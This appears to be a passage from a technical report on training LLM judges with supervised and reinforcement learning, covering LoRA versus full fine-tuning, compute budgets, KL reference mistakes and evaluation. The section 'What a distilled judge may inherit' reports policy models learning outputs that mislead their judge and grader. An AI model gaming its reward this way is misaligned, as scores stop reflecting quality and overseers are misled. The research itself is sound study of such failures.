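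The model without its adapter is the right reference only if *W* already includes the supervised training, so the builder has to merge the supervised adapter into *W* before adding a new one for RL. Otherwise, the reference is the model from before supervised training, and the penalty pulls the judge away from what it learned in that training.

The saving also depends on using a penalty. RM-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001 and TIR-Judge 0.01, so both needed a reference. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that the penalty didn't improve their judges and left it out.

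### GPU-hours in published recipes

Liu, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of up to 8B parameters as reasoning judges, with about 164,000 examples. One pass of supervised training took around 10 hours on eight A100 GPUs, and the best judges needed two or three passes. RL took around 20 hours per 100 steps on 32 A100s and gave the best results after 100 to 200 steps. RL therefore used about three to eight times as much compute as the supervised stage, and they attribute the improvement from it mainly to better formatting.

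Xu, Chen and colleagues spent far less on the 8B versions of TIR-Judge, which they trained on about 26,000 examples with faster H100 GPUs. The table gives GPU-hours:

| Judge | GPU | Sampling judgments | Supervised stage | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | A100 | not listed | 160–240 | 640–1,280 |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | H100 | 12 | 8 | 68 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | H100 | 28 | 20 | 184 |

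RL took the larger share each time. DeepSeek-GRM was an exception, because its supervised data included more than a million general examples.

Xu, Chen and colleagues' cost estimates come to about $3.00 per GPU-hour for Zero and $2.40 for Distill, on the same hardware. At the same hourly rate, the difference in their total costs would be a little smaller.

Chen and colleagues trained the 7B RM-R1 judge on one machine with eight H100s, the 14B on two such machines and the 32B on four, so each hour of training used 8, 16 or 32 GPU-hours. One pass through their 64,000 RL examples takes about 62 updates and 448,000 rollouts.

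Using a judge can take more compute than training it. When Liu, Yu and colleagues used their reasoning judges as the reward for another model, they set aside 32 A100s to run the judge for about 120 hours, or about 3,840 GPU-hours. That is at least two and a half times what they used to train a judge. LoRA doesn't reduce the compute needed to run a judge, because once the adapter is merged into the model, the judge runs at the same speed as one trained with full fine-tuning.

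### A budget for an 8B judge on eight GPUs

Suppose a builder has one machine with eight H100s of 80 GB each. With full fine-tuning, the builder can divide the 128 GB of training state and the 16 GB reference model among the GPUs, at 18 GB each. Keeping a complete copy of the model on every GPU for generation raises this to 34 GB and leaves 46 GB for activations and the KV cache. LoRA would need 33 GB per GPU if nothing is divided, or about 18 GB if the training copy is divided in the same way. Both methods fit, so memory alone is not a reason to choose LoRA on this machine.

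On eight 24 GB GPUs, full fine-tuning would fit only if the builder also split the generation copy across the GPUs, and even then it would use 20 GB per GPU and leave almost nothing for activations. LoRA would need about 4 GB per GPU with everything split. On a single 24 GB GPU, two 16-bit copies of the model don't fit even with LoRA, so the builder would need either 4-bit weights or one copy shared between training and generation. If a run still runs out of memory, *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) suggests checking the weights held on the GPU, the KV cache and how the model is split.

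The time depends mostly on how many judgments the model writes. TIR-Judge-Distill's RL stage covered about 26,000 examples twice with eight rollouts each. That is roughly 420,000 judgments in 68 GPU-hours, or 6,200 per GPU-hour. If Liu, Yu and colleagues' batch of 2,048 counts prompts rather than rollouts, their judges wrote about 2,560 per GPU-hour, on slower GPUs. These two rates give a plausible range for a plan with 10,000 teacher judgments and 20,000 labelled pairs for RL:

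| Item | Judgments written in training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised stage, one pass | none | 8 |
| Three short RL trials from different checkpoints | 96,000 | 15–38 |
| Main RL run, two passes with eight rollouts | 320,000 | 52–125 |
| Testing ten checkpoints on 1,000 pairs in both orders | 20,000 | 3–8 |
| **Total** | **436,000** | **78–179** |

The machine would need 10 to 22 hours. At $3.00 per GPU-hour, computing would cost $234 to $537, and a teacher at TIR-Judge's price would add $130. A second main run, to measure how much the result varies by chance, would add $155 to $375. Switching to LoRA would change these figures very little, but halving the number of rollouts or the length of the traces could cut the RL cost by nearly half.

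## Choosing adapters or full training for each stage

A builder can choose LoRA or full fine-tuning separately for each stage. SFT on long traces gives a model far more to store than RL on right-or-wrong rewards, so a small adapter is more likely to be enough for RL than for SFT. But for a warm start of a few thousand traces, LoRA should work for both stages if its learning rate is high enough. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, so applying these conclusions to judges is partly an inference.

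### How much each stage has to store

The argument about storage comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested when LoRA matches full fine-tuning. In SFT, the model learns from every token of a written judgment. The loss is usually about 1 bit per token, so memorising a 500-token judgment takes about 500 bits. In RL, a rollout of any length earns one of two rewards, which provides at most 1 bit.

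The reason is that each rollout's contribution to the update, *G*, is the product of two things. One is the direction that would make the rollout more likely, and the other is its advantage, *A*. The direction depends only on what the judge wrote, so information about the reward can enter the update only through the advantage:

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(A)$$

Here *R* is the unknown rule that assigns rewards, *I* is how much the update reveals about that rule, and *H*(*A*) is the entropy of the advantage, in bits. If the judge is right half the time, a right-or-wrong reward carries up to 1 bit. If it is right 90% of the time, the limit is 0.47 bits, so a good warm start leaves less for RL to store. A reward with more possible values can carry more, but the limit is still only 4 bits for 16 equally likely values.

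The table applies this to an 8B judge at the scale of some published recipes. It assumes 500 tokens per supervised example, 2 bits of storage per trained weight and 2.7 million trained weights per unit of rank.

| Training data | Information, at most | Rank needed to store it |
|---|---|---|
| 8,700 traces, as in RM-R1's warm start | 4.4 million bits | 1 |
| 150,000 traces, as in Xiaohongshu's | 75 million bits | 14 |
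| 1.26 million examples, as in DeepSeek-GRM's supervised stage | 628 million bits | about 116 |
| 448,000 rollouts, as in one pass of RM-R1's RL | 0.4 million bits | 1 |

These ranks are rough guides. A judge doesn't need to memorise its training data, so the estimates for SFT are probably too high. But an adapter with enough capacity can still learn slowly, which the calculation doesn't account for.

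### Where LoRA matched full fine-tuning

Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512, and searched for the best learning rate in every setting. In SFT on instruction-following and reasoning data, high-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

In RL, Llama-3.1-8B reached the same peak accuracy with a rank-1 adapter as with full fine-tuning on two sets of mathematics problems. The harder set supplied at most 320,000 bits of information, from 10,000 problems with 32 rollouts each, while the adapter had about 3 million weights. On a larger and more difficult dataset, the learning curves for Qwen3-8B-Base were almost identical across adapter ranks and full fine-tuning.

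These results depend on three settings that are easy to get wrong. First, the adapter has to cover the MLP matrices, which process each token separately and hold most of the model's weights. Many recipes adapt only the attention matrices, which combine information from different tokens. Attention-only adapters did worse than MLP-only adapters with about the same number of weights, in both SFT and RL.

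The best learning rate for LoRA was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, again in both stages. If full fine-tuning would use 2 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and 10⁻⁶ for RL, LoRA should start near 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵. For runs of fewer than about 100 updates, the lab suggests 15 times. *B* starts at zero, and while it is small, changes to *A* have almost no effect, so a new adapter learns slowly at first.

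LoRA also did worse than full training with large batches in some SFT runs, and a higher rank didn't help. The gap was small with 32 examples per batch. Both methods did best with small batches anyway, so this matters little to a builder.

Later work mostly supports the finding that RL needs few trained weights. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) reports that LoRA-XS, which trains only a small square matrix between two frozen ones, keeps most of the reasoning gain from full fine-tuning under GRPO. *SRPO* (2026) trains models on their own outputs with feedback on every token. With a rank-128 adapter, it reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's score of 73.3 on AIME 2024, a gap of about half a question on the 30-question test.

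Refinements of LoRA that help in SFT may not help in RL. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) tested giving a higher rank to layers with larger gradients, using GRPO on a 1.5B model, and accuracy was 4.5 points lower than with the same rank in every layer. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) cites evidence that PiSSA and MiLoRA, two variants that speed up SFT, can do worse than ordinary LoRA in RL or make training unstable. Ordinary LoRA with the same rank in every layer is the safer choice.

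### Where LoRA collapsed or fell behind

A high rank can do harm in RL. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) applied GRPO directly to the base version of Qwen3-8B, in one pass through 5,399 hard mathematics problems. Larger batches meant fewer updates because the number of problems was fixed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Rank | 64 rollouts per update | 128 rollouts | 256 rollouts |
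|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 78.1 | 64.0 | 20.3 |
| 64 | 73.1 | 8.7 | 6.0 |
| 128 | 4.7 | 4.1 | 3.3 |
| 256 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.5 |

With 64 rollouts per update, rank 1 reached 79.3% and full fine-tuning reached 77.3%. This difference means little because full fine-tuning averaged 73.2% over three runs, with a spread of 7.6 points. The collapse at high rank is much larger than that spread, and a second run at ranks 64 and 256 gave nearly the same pattern.

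Thinking Machines Lab saw no collapse at rank 128 with the same base model. Kazakov and Javat used one learning rate for all ranks, so tuning it might help. But this doesn't fully explain the different results, because the lab found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. The two teams also used different learning-rate schedules and numbers of updates. Kazakov and Javat warn that the limits may differ after a supervised stage, so a builder shouldn't treat rank 64 as a fixed boundary. Still, a low rank was at least as accurate on these problems, so there is little reason to start RL with a high one.

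On logic puzzles, a rank-8 adapter scored 11.8% and full fine-tuning scored 19.1%. The adapter had more than enough capacity, with 22 million weights to store at most about 80,000 bits of information from training. It may have learned too slowly, or the gap may be partly chance, because each method had only one run.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical questions, using existing models as judges and their scores as the reward. The adapters were in the model being judged, and the study did not train the judges. The scores below are for 1,000 prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark on which the model scored 0.266 before this training.

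| Source of the reward | Full fine-tuning | LoRA, rank 32 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.296 | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.317 | 0.295 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, ignoring answers on which they strongly disagreed | 0.330 | 0.295 |

A better reward produced a better model with full fine-tuning, but all three rewards led to the same score with LoRA. Liu, Harrington and colleagues suggest that the adapter had too little capacity, but that explanation doesn't fit the numbers well. Even if each of the 6,400 training rollouts provided 4 bits of information, the total would be about 26,000 bits, while a rank-32 adapter on a model of this size has tens of millions of weights.

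The learning rate is a more likely cause. Both methods used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for only 100 updates, but Thinking Machines Lab's rule calls for 10 to 15 times that rate for LoRA. All three LoRA runs may have ended before the rewards had time to make a difference. A run with a higher rate would test this, but the paper doesn't include one. A builder who compares candidate judges by training a model against each should check the learning rate first, because an undertrained adapter could make a good judge look no better than a poor one.

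LoRA's one advantage here was that models trained with it gave answers two to four times shorter, whereas several of the judges had pushed the fully trained models towards very long answers. Slower training would also explain this, since answers lengthened as training went on.

### A 72B judge with a rank-8 adapter

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, used LoRA to train a very large judge that reads screenshots of an AI agent operating a computer and decides whether the agent completed its task. They started from Qwen2.5-VL-72B and trained a rank-8 adapter on about 4,700 judgments by GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, keeping only those that matched the known outcome. Training took 370 updates on 32 A100 GPUs, with no RL.

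On AgentRewardBench, a test of judges for web agents, the judge's precision (the share of runs it called successful that actually succeeded) rose from 64.5% to 73.5%. Its recall (the share of successful runs it recognised) fell from 83.4% to 79.0%. The judge became stricter, which suits its purpose because calling a failed run successful would reward the agent for failing.

The gain was much smaller on ScienceBoard, a set of tasks in scientific software, where precision rose from 41.5% to 43.7%. Running the trained judge four times and accepting a success only if all four verdicts agreed raised precision to 58.6%. So a small adapter can change a 72B judge noticeably with little data, but repeated judging helped far more on less familiar tasks. Sun and colleagues didn't fully train the same judge, so we don't know whether full training would have worked better than the adapter.

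### SFT and RL with the same adapter settings

*CEDAR-GRPO* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026) compared SFT and RL under the same adapter settings. It trained models to find the best explanation for a set of observations. Some of the tasks resemble pairwise judging, because the model picks the more plausible of two explanations. Both methods used rank-64 adapters on 4-bit weights, a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the same 1,920 training examples. The table gives the change in average accuracy, in points, on 11 unfamiliar tasks.

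| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on written reasoning | −0.41 | −0.42 |
| GRPO, right or wrong | +5.91 | +3.77 |
| GRPO, with added rewards for the reasoning | +8.15 | +7.31 |

Another model supplied the added rewards by checking whether the reasoning covered the evidence and moved from it to the explanation. All local training ran on one consumer GPU with 32 GB of memory, so RL with adapters is practical on modest hardware, at least when the reward model runs elsewhere.

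The comparison favoured RL, so it doesn't establish that adapters work for RL but fail for SFT. A learning rate of 10⁻⁵ is reasonable for LoRA in RL but low for LoRA in SFT. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes a 27B model that reasons in Turkish, used 2 × 10⁻⁴ with the same rank for its supervised stage. The supervised traces may also have been poor. Gemini was given the correct answer when it wrote them, and they were usually only a few sentences long, so training on them could have shortened the models' own reasoning.

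Limited adapter capacity is an unlikely cause, because the traces held fewer than 900,000 tokens and a rank-64 adapter has far more weights than that. Salimi and colleagues trained each model with either SFT or RL, never both, and did not test full training. Their results are good evidence for RL with adapters, but they don't show whether to use an adapter or full training for a judge's warm start.

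### Handing the judge from SFT to RL

If the supervised stage used LoRA, the builder has to decide what happens to that adapter before RL. Let *W* be the original weights and Δ₁ the change from the supervised adapter. The judge starts RL with the weights *W* + Δ₁ whichever way the builder handles it, but switching off the trainable adapter gives different models:

| Hand-over | Model with the trainable adapter off |
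|---|---|
| Continue training the same adapter | *W*, the original model |
| Merge the adapter into the weights and add a new one | *W* + Δ₁, the supervised judge |
| Freeze the adapter and add a second one on top | *W* + Δ₁, if the first stays on |

After full fine-tuning in the supervised stage, the builder can add a new adapter to the resulting weights for reinforcement learning. Switching the adapter off restores the supervised judge.

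The first row of the table shows the KL trap described earlier. If the training program disables a continued adapter to get its reference model, the KL penalty works against the warm start.

Suppose the supervised judge opens its trace with a rubric and gives the rubric's first token a probability of 0.8, while the original model gave it 0.05. If the original model is wrongly used as the reference, the probability ratio is 0.0625, so the KL estimate for that token is 0.0625 + 2.77 − 1, or about 1.84. With the supervised judge as the reference, the estimate would start at zero. At a coefficient of 0.04, the wrong reference adds a penalty of 0.07 on this one token before RL has changed anything. At 0.001 the penalty is only 0.002, but it recurs wherever SFT changed the judge's token probabilities, and a trace has hundreds of tokens.

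The mistake is easy to detect from the logged KL at the start of RL, which should be almost exactly zero because the judge and its reference should be the same model. If it isn't, the program is probably using the wrong reference. A builder who wants to continue training the same adapter can save a frozen copy and load it whenever the program computes reference probabilities. The problem doesn't arise without a KL penalty.

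Merging is usually simplest when the frozen weights are in 16 bits. It also lets the builder choose a lower rank for RL, whereas continuing the adapter keeps the rank chosen for SFT. The learning rate needs care either way, because the same rate can change the judge much faster with a continued adapter, whose *B* is already large, than with a new one.

With 4-bit weights, merging can erase part of the supervised training. In the earlier NF4 example, a weight of 0.02 rounds to about 0.0197. If SFT raises that weight to 0.021, it still rounds to the same level, so storing the merged weights in 4 bits again erases the change. Keeping the supervised adapter frozen and training a second one on top avoids this. If the builder merges anyway, the merged judge is worth testing on held-out pairs before RL begins.

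### Several judges on one base model

Adapters also reduce the memory needed to run several judges. Thinking Machines Lab notes that common inference programs can keep many adapters in memory and use them in the same batch. Four merged 8B judges need 64 GB for their weights, while one shared base model with four rank-40 adapters needs about 17 GB.

Merging between stages seems to rule this out, because each RL adapter then belongs to a different set of merged weights. But the builder can combine the two adapters from each judge into one that fits the original model:

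$$s_1B_1A_1 + s_2B_2A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} s_1B_1 & s_2B_2 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} A_1 \\ A_2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the scaling factors α/*r* of the two adapters. A rank-32 adapter from SFT and a rank-8 adapter from RL combine into one rank-40 adapter with the same effect. Alternatively, several judges can share one supervised stage. The builder merges the SFT adapter into the base model once, then trains a separate RL adapter for each kind of judging, such as safety or search relevance. Full fine-tuning in the supervised stage also allows this.

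LoRA may also reduce forgetting, the loss of abilities that the training data doesn't exercise. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2024 paper by Biderman and colleagues on the trade-off between learning and forgetting, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. The adapter leaves the original model intact, so the builder can switch back to it for other work. But the judge can still lose abilities while the adapter is on, because a low-rank change can still be large. J4R's judge became worse at comparing responses for helpfulness and safety after RL on narrow data, and an adapter trained on the same data could have the same fault. A builder should test for forgetting whichever method they use.

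### A larger judge with LoRA or a smaller one trained fully

The memory LoRA saves can go towards a larger model. By the earlier estimate, RL on an 8B judge takes about 160 GB with full fine-tuning, before activations and the KV cache. With LoRA, a 32B judge takes about 132 GB.

Model size often affects a judge's performance more than the choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning. Going from 7B to 32B raised the average score of RM-R1's warm-started judges by 7.3 points, whereas well-tuned LoRA came close to full fine-tuning in RL. But the benefit of size varies, and TIR-Judge-Zero's pairwise judges did about equally well at 4B and 8B. None of these experiments compares a large judge trained with LoRA against a small one trained fully, so the comparison relies on results from different models and tasks.

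A 32B judge also needs about four times as much computation per token as an 8B judge, both in RL and in use. Liu, Yu and colleagues set aside about 3,840 GPU-hours for judging, and the same work could take around 15,000 with a 32B judge. The larger model is therefore better suited to occasional evaluation than to supplying rewards throughout another model's training.

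## Testing the judge, including as a reward for another model

A judge can agree with held-out labels and still give harmful rewards when used to train another model. Tests on the judge alone take a few GPU-hours and help identify which training stage went wrong. Builders who plan to train a model with the judge's rewards also need a trial run of that training, because the model will start writing responses unlike any in the test set.

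### Agreement on held-out pairs

The builder should run the untrained model, the supervised checkpoint and the final judge on the same held-out pairs, because the final score alone doesn't show how much each stage contributed. The difference in accuracy between two versions depends only on the pairs that one judges correctly and the other doesn't. Suppose that, on 1,000 pairs, RL corrects 60 of the checkpoint's mistakes and introduces 40 new ones. Accuracy rises by 2 points, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40)/1,000, or 1 point. If RL instead corrects 220 mistakes and introduces 200, accuracy also rises by 2 points, but the standard error is about 2 points, so the gain could easily be due to chance.

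*Beyond Correctness* (de Oliveira, Gwinnutt and colleagues, 2026) completes the comparison by including an RL-only judge, using five medical tasks. All the judges started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and used LoRA, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the judgments for SFT. The study needed no new human labels because a program altered correct answers by known amounts. In one question about kidney function, one response puts the patient's adjusted weight at 52.35 kg and the other at 52.7 kg, which changes the result from 35.33 to 35.57 mL/min.

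The judge trained with both stages did best, averaging 81% accuracy. The judge trained with RL alone scored 6 points below the untrained model, and de Oliveira and colleagues conclude that RL needs a supervised stage first in this field. That is hard to reconcile with J1, which improved on the same starting model with the same kind of reward and no SFT. The RL learning rate was low for LoRA, but a low rate should leave a judge's accuracy close to where it began rather than well below it. The team also dropped its Qwen runs because the outputs often broke the format in the training software, so the set-up may have been faulty.

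Their method of making pairs is useful whatever the cause, because the program ranks the altered answers by quality and a builder can choose pairs that are close in quality or far apart. The best judge was right on 69% of the closest pairs, 83% of the middle group and 90% of the most distant. Average accuracy depends heavily on how many easy pairs the test contains, so it is hard to interpret without this breakdown.

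### Orders, repeats and unreadable verdicts

Judging each pair in both orders separates verdicts that flip when the order changes from verdicts that are wrong both times. In J4R, RL with EIS-GRPO made CompassJudger's verdicts on JudgeBench flip far less often, but the share of pairs it got wrong in both orders rose from 19.8% to 24.2%. In net terms, about a third of the flips that RL removed became consistent errors.

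*JudgePanel* reports position bias in most of the specialised judges it tested. If the supervised checkpoint already favours one position, the builder should look for an imbalance in the supervised data. If the bias appears only later, the problem is in the RL stage.

Repeating a judgment with the responses in the same order measures a different kind of instability. De Oliveira and colleagues had the model judge each pair three times, then subtracted the share of pairs it got right every time from the share it got right at least once. The gap was 8 percentage points for the untrained model and 5 after both stages of training.

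Unreadable verdicts should be counted separately. A judge that is right on 90% of its readable verdicts but gives unreadable output 8% of the time has a real accuracy of 83%. In the medical experiment, unreadable responses averaged 3.6% after RL alone and 1.6% after both stages. A high rate after supervised training is less worrying than one at the end of training, because RL usually fixes it.

### Whether the reasons are sound

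A program or another model can check whether a judge's reasons support its verdict, but false reasons can support it too. *Judging the Justification* (2026) gives an example where response B makes a conversion error and concludes "about 5 minutes". Two sampled judgments favor response A, but one identifies the error while the other calls B's conclusion correct and favors A mostly for its presentation. Both get almost full marks for supporting their verdict, and only separate scores for soundness and coverage distinguish them.

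Human reasons make a better standard. Wang and colleagues asked models to compare two sets of advertisements, A and B, for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The human annotator noted that A left out the product's name, used hashtags and broke the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, as the annotator had, but o3 matched three of the annotator's four points and o3-mini matched none. o3-mini praised B for its emoji and for a heading with a promise to keep within the limit.

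The test matches each human point to at most one of the judge's reasons, so a single vague reason can't count several times. The choice of matching model made little difference, and scores from two matching models were almost perfectly correlated (R² = 0.98). Even the best judges matched only about 40% of the human points, so a builder should compare checkpoints rather than expect a score near 100%.

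If this score is low at the supervised checkpoint, the teacher's traces are the likely cause. If it falls during RL while accuracy holds steady, the judge is probably learning shortcuts.

### Unfamiliar tasks and newer responses

A judge can fail on a new format even when the subject is familiar. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained judges to answer questions about single images, then asked them to choose between two images. The supervised judge scored 55.8% on matching images to text and 49.4% on safety, which is no better than guessing. The RL judge scored 60.6% and 82.2%. Lin and colleagues traced a similar failure to training prompts that never varied, so the supervised prompts are worth varying before concluding that SFT itself is the cause.

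*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that most fine-tuned judges struggled with responses from models newer than those in their training data, but had little trouble with responses from older models. All the judges did worse on questions they hadn't seen in training. A held-out set should therefore contain new questions, not just new pairs of answers to questions used in training.

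Comparisons between published judges reveal much less about the two stages. *JudgePanel* concluded that RL alone is insufficient because RL-only judges trailed similarly sized judges that had supervised training, but those judges also differed in their starting models and data.

### Training other models against the judge

The most direct evidence on the two stages comes from Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, who trained small judges and then used them to train other models. They used OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b instead of human annotators. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the team used those scores as labels to train judges built from Qwen3. The same model also graded the models that the team later trained against those judges.

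Some judges learned by SFT to give a score with no reasoning. For the reasoning judges, SFT on gpt-oss-120b's traces and scores came first, followed by GRPO with a squared-error reward scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat s - s)^2}{81}$$

Here *ŝ* is the judge's score and *s* the label. An invalid score earned −1. The remaining judges were RL-only.

The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the disagreement between two sets of scores and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. The table shows alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The last column shows how gpt-oss-120b graded the models trained against each judge.

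| Judge | Agreement | Grades from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, score only | 87.82 | Fell as training went on |
| 14B, score only, given rubrics by gpt-oss-120b | 89.72 | Fell |
| 4B, RL-only | 85.10 | Fell |
| 8B, RL-only | 85.99 | Fell |
| 4B, distillation then RL | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| 8B, distillation then RL | 89.34 | Kept rising |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct were trained for up to 1,200 steps on prompts that the judges hadn't seen. Every judge's own scores for the models trained on its rewards rose towards the maximum, so failures didn't show up in the training reward. When the distilled judges supplied the reward, gpt-oss-120b's grades also rose, slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster.

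Agreement didn't predict these results. The 4B judges with and without distillation differed in agreement by only 0.84 on a test of 738 responses, yet led to opposite outcomes. The 14B judge with rubrics failed despite having the highest agreement in the table.

Even models trained against a distilled 1.7B judge eventually got worse, though less severely than with a score-only judge of that size. When Liu, Yu and colleagues distilled shorter reasoning traces into an 8B judge, agreement fell from 89.34 with 982 tokens of reasoning to 85.99 with 200 tokens and 79.88 with 43. Models trained against the two judges with shorter reasoning also did worse on average. In tests with the 14B score-only judge, adding a KL penalty to the model being trained didn't prevent the decline at any of four strengths.

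RL after distillation mainly fixed malformed output, such as endless repetition, which the distilled judges produced 5–10% of the time before RL and less than 1% after. So most of the difference between these judges and the RL-only ones seems to have come from the supervised stage.

### What a distilled judge may inherit

The high grades came from outputs that misled gpt-oss-120b as well as the small judges.

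This weakens the case for distillation considerably. Liu, Yu and colleagues conclude that access to the teacher's reasoning was essential. It was essential for earning high grades from that teacher, but high grades no longer meant good answers. A builder using RL-only judges would have seen gpt-oss-120b's grades fall and had reason to stop, whereas the same check with distilled judges would have encouraged the builder to continue.

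One explanation is that the student inherited its teacher's weaknesses, so another model can learn to exploit them and the teacher won't detect this. But many judges may share some weaknesses. One of the trained Llama models also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, where GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training, compared its answers with those of a fixed model. Scoring the same outputs with the RL-only judges would help separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

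The experiment's design also favours distillation, because the same model wrote the traces, supplied the labels and graded the result. A builder who distils from one model but wants the judge to match human preferences has no reason to expect the same advantage.

Lai and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b's reasons missed the point in 37.9% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 and 16.2% on RewardBench 2. They again used Gemini 3 Pro as the standard, so some of these cases may be legitimate differences of opinion. Rejection sampling would still keep all of these judgments, because their verdicts are correct.

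A student can also reason badly when its teacher reasons well. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026), distillation made models more accurate on medical questions but increased the share of faulty steps in their reasoning. On one set of 500 questions, that share rose from 28.8% to 46.2%, while the teacher's traces had the fewest faults. These models answered questions rather than judging responses, but the result suggests that the builder of a judge has to read the student's traces as well as the teacher's.

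The safest check doesn't rely on a language model. *PROBE* (2026) trained a model to test whether AI agents follow their rules, with an LLM judge helping to decide when an agent had broken one. For a critical rule about making changes without confirmation, the number of violations the judge flagged rose from 133 to 302 during training. A program that checked the same rule confirmed none of them, and human annotators found that every flag they reviewed for that rule was wrong.

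### How well simpler tests predict the outcome

Training another model to test a judge is slow, so a quicker test that predicts the result would be useful. Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, the share of judgments with both the right verdict and sound reasons. They compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a published reasoning judge. On HelpSteer3, the two had almost the same accuracy (74.1% for Qwen3-14B and 74.7% for RRM-32B), but Qwen3-14B had higher fidelity (44.5% against 30.6%). A Qwen3-8B model trained with rewards from Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with rewards from RRM-32B collapsed.

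Across all the judges in that study, fidelity on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.95 with the performance of the trained models, and accuracy at only 0.37. RRM-32B accounts for much of the difference. The paper's results for the other six judges give correlations of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy. Fidelity is therefore valuable for catching a judge like RRM-32B, but the evidence that accuracy is nearly useless rests largely on that one judge.

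Training against judges that gave better reasons led to better models. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average score on eight benchmarks after training against each judge. Its average before training was 53.9.

| Judge | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| RL on verdicts alone | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| RL on verdicts and reasons | 59.7 | 61.7 |

RL on verdicts alone hardly changed how well the judge worked as a reward. Wang and colleagues saw a similar benefit from rewarding reasons. A model trained with their judge as the reward scored 69.1% on creative writing, compared with 62.0% for one whose judge had learned from verdicts alone.

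In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested existing models as judges of medical, legal and financial answers. Three frontier models from different companies supplied the reference verdicts. On hard medical questions, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-8B agreed with the references about equally well, with F1 scores near 0.76. Training with Gemma's rewards produced one of the best models, but Qwen3-8B fell below its starting score when it was trained as its own judge. Very low agreement was still a warning sign, since training with a judge whose F1 score was 0.54 made Qwen3-1.7B much worse.

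Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat their runs under controlled conditions, so small differences between judges mean little. They also didn't test whether the trained models had learned to exploit their judges.

### Tied rewards

A judge that is usually right can still give GRPO little to learn from if it gives many responses the same score. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, a September 2026 study, measured this in two ways. The tie rate is the average share of response pairs in a group with equal rewards:

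$$\text{tie rate} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac{\text{tied pairs in group } g}{\binom{m_g}{2}}$$

Here 𝒢 is the set of groups and *m*_g is the number of responses in group *g*. If the eight responses in a group receive six rewards of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0, the six equal rewards form 15 tied pairs out of 28, a tie rate of 54%. The uniform-group rate is the share of groups in which every reward is equal, so the group in this example doesn't count as uniform.

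The study used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and gpt-oss-20B, without further training, to judge answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria. It then used their verdicts to train two small Qwen models, and gpt-oss-120b graded the trained models' answers. Scoring each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced ties in all eight settings. It also produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with gpt-oss-20B as the judge. Ten or more wins out of 16 would happen by chance about 23% of the time, so the overall result is weak, though the result for gpt-oss-20B is more convincing.

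With gpt-oss-20B, the finer scores were less accurate in all four settings. Zhang, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that judgment quality and usefulness can diverge. But the two accuracy figures aren't strictly comparable, because a score of 7 against a reference of 8 counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict gets no partial credit. Partial credit also makes repeated scores look more stable than repeated verdicts.

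Ties didn't predict the outcome well either. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, with gpt-oss-20B as the judge:

| Judge's output | Tie rate | Uniform groups | HealthBench | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons, then verdict | 34.8% | 6.2% | 0.261 | 0.321 |
| Verdict only | 69.4% | 38.8% | 0.262 | 0.323 |
| Verdict, then reasons | 36.2% | 8.4% | 0.261 | 0.325 |

Leaving out the reasons doubled the tie rate and made more than a third of the groups useless, but the trained model was just as good. So a high tie rate wastes computation, but it doesn't necessarily mean the judge will fail.

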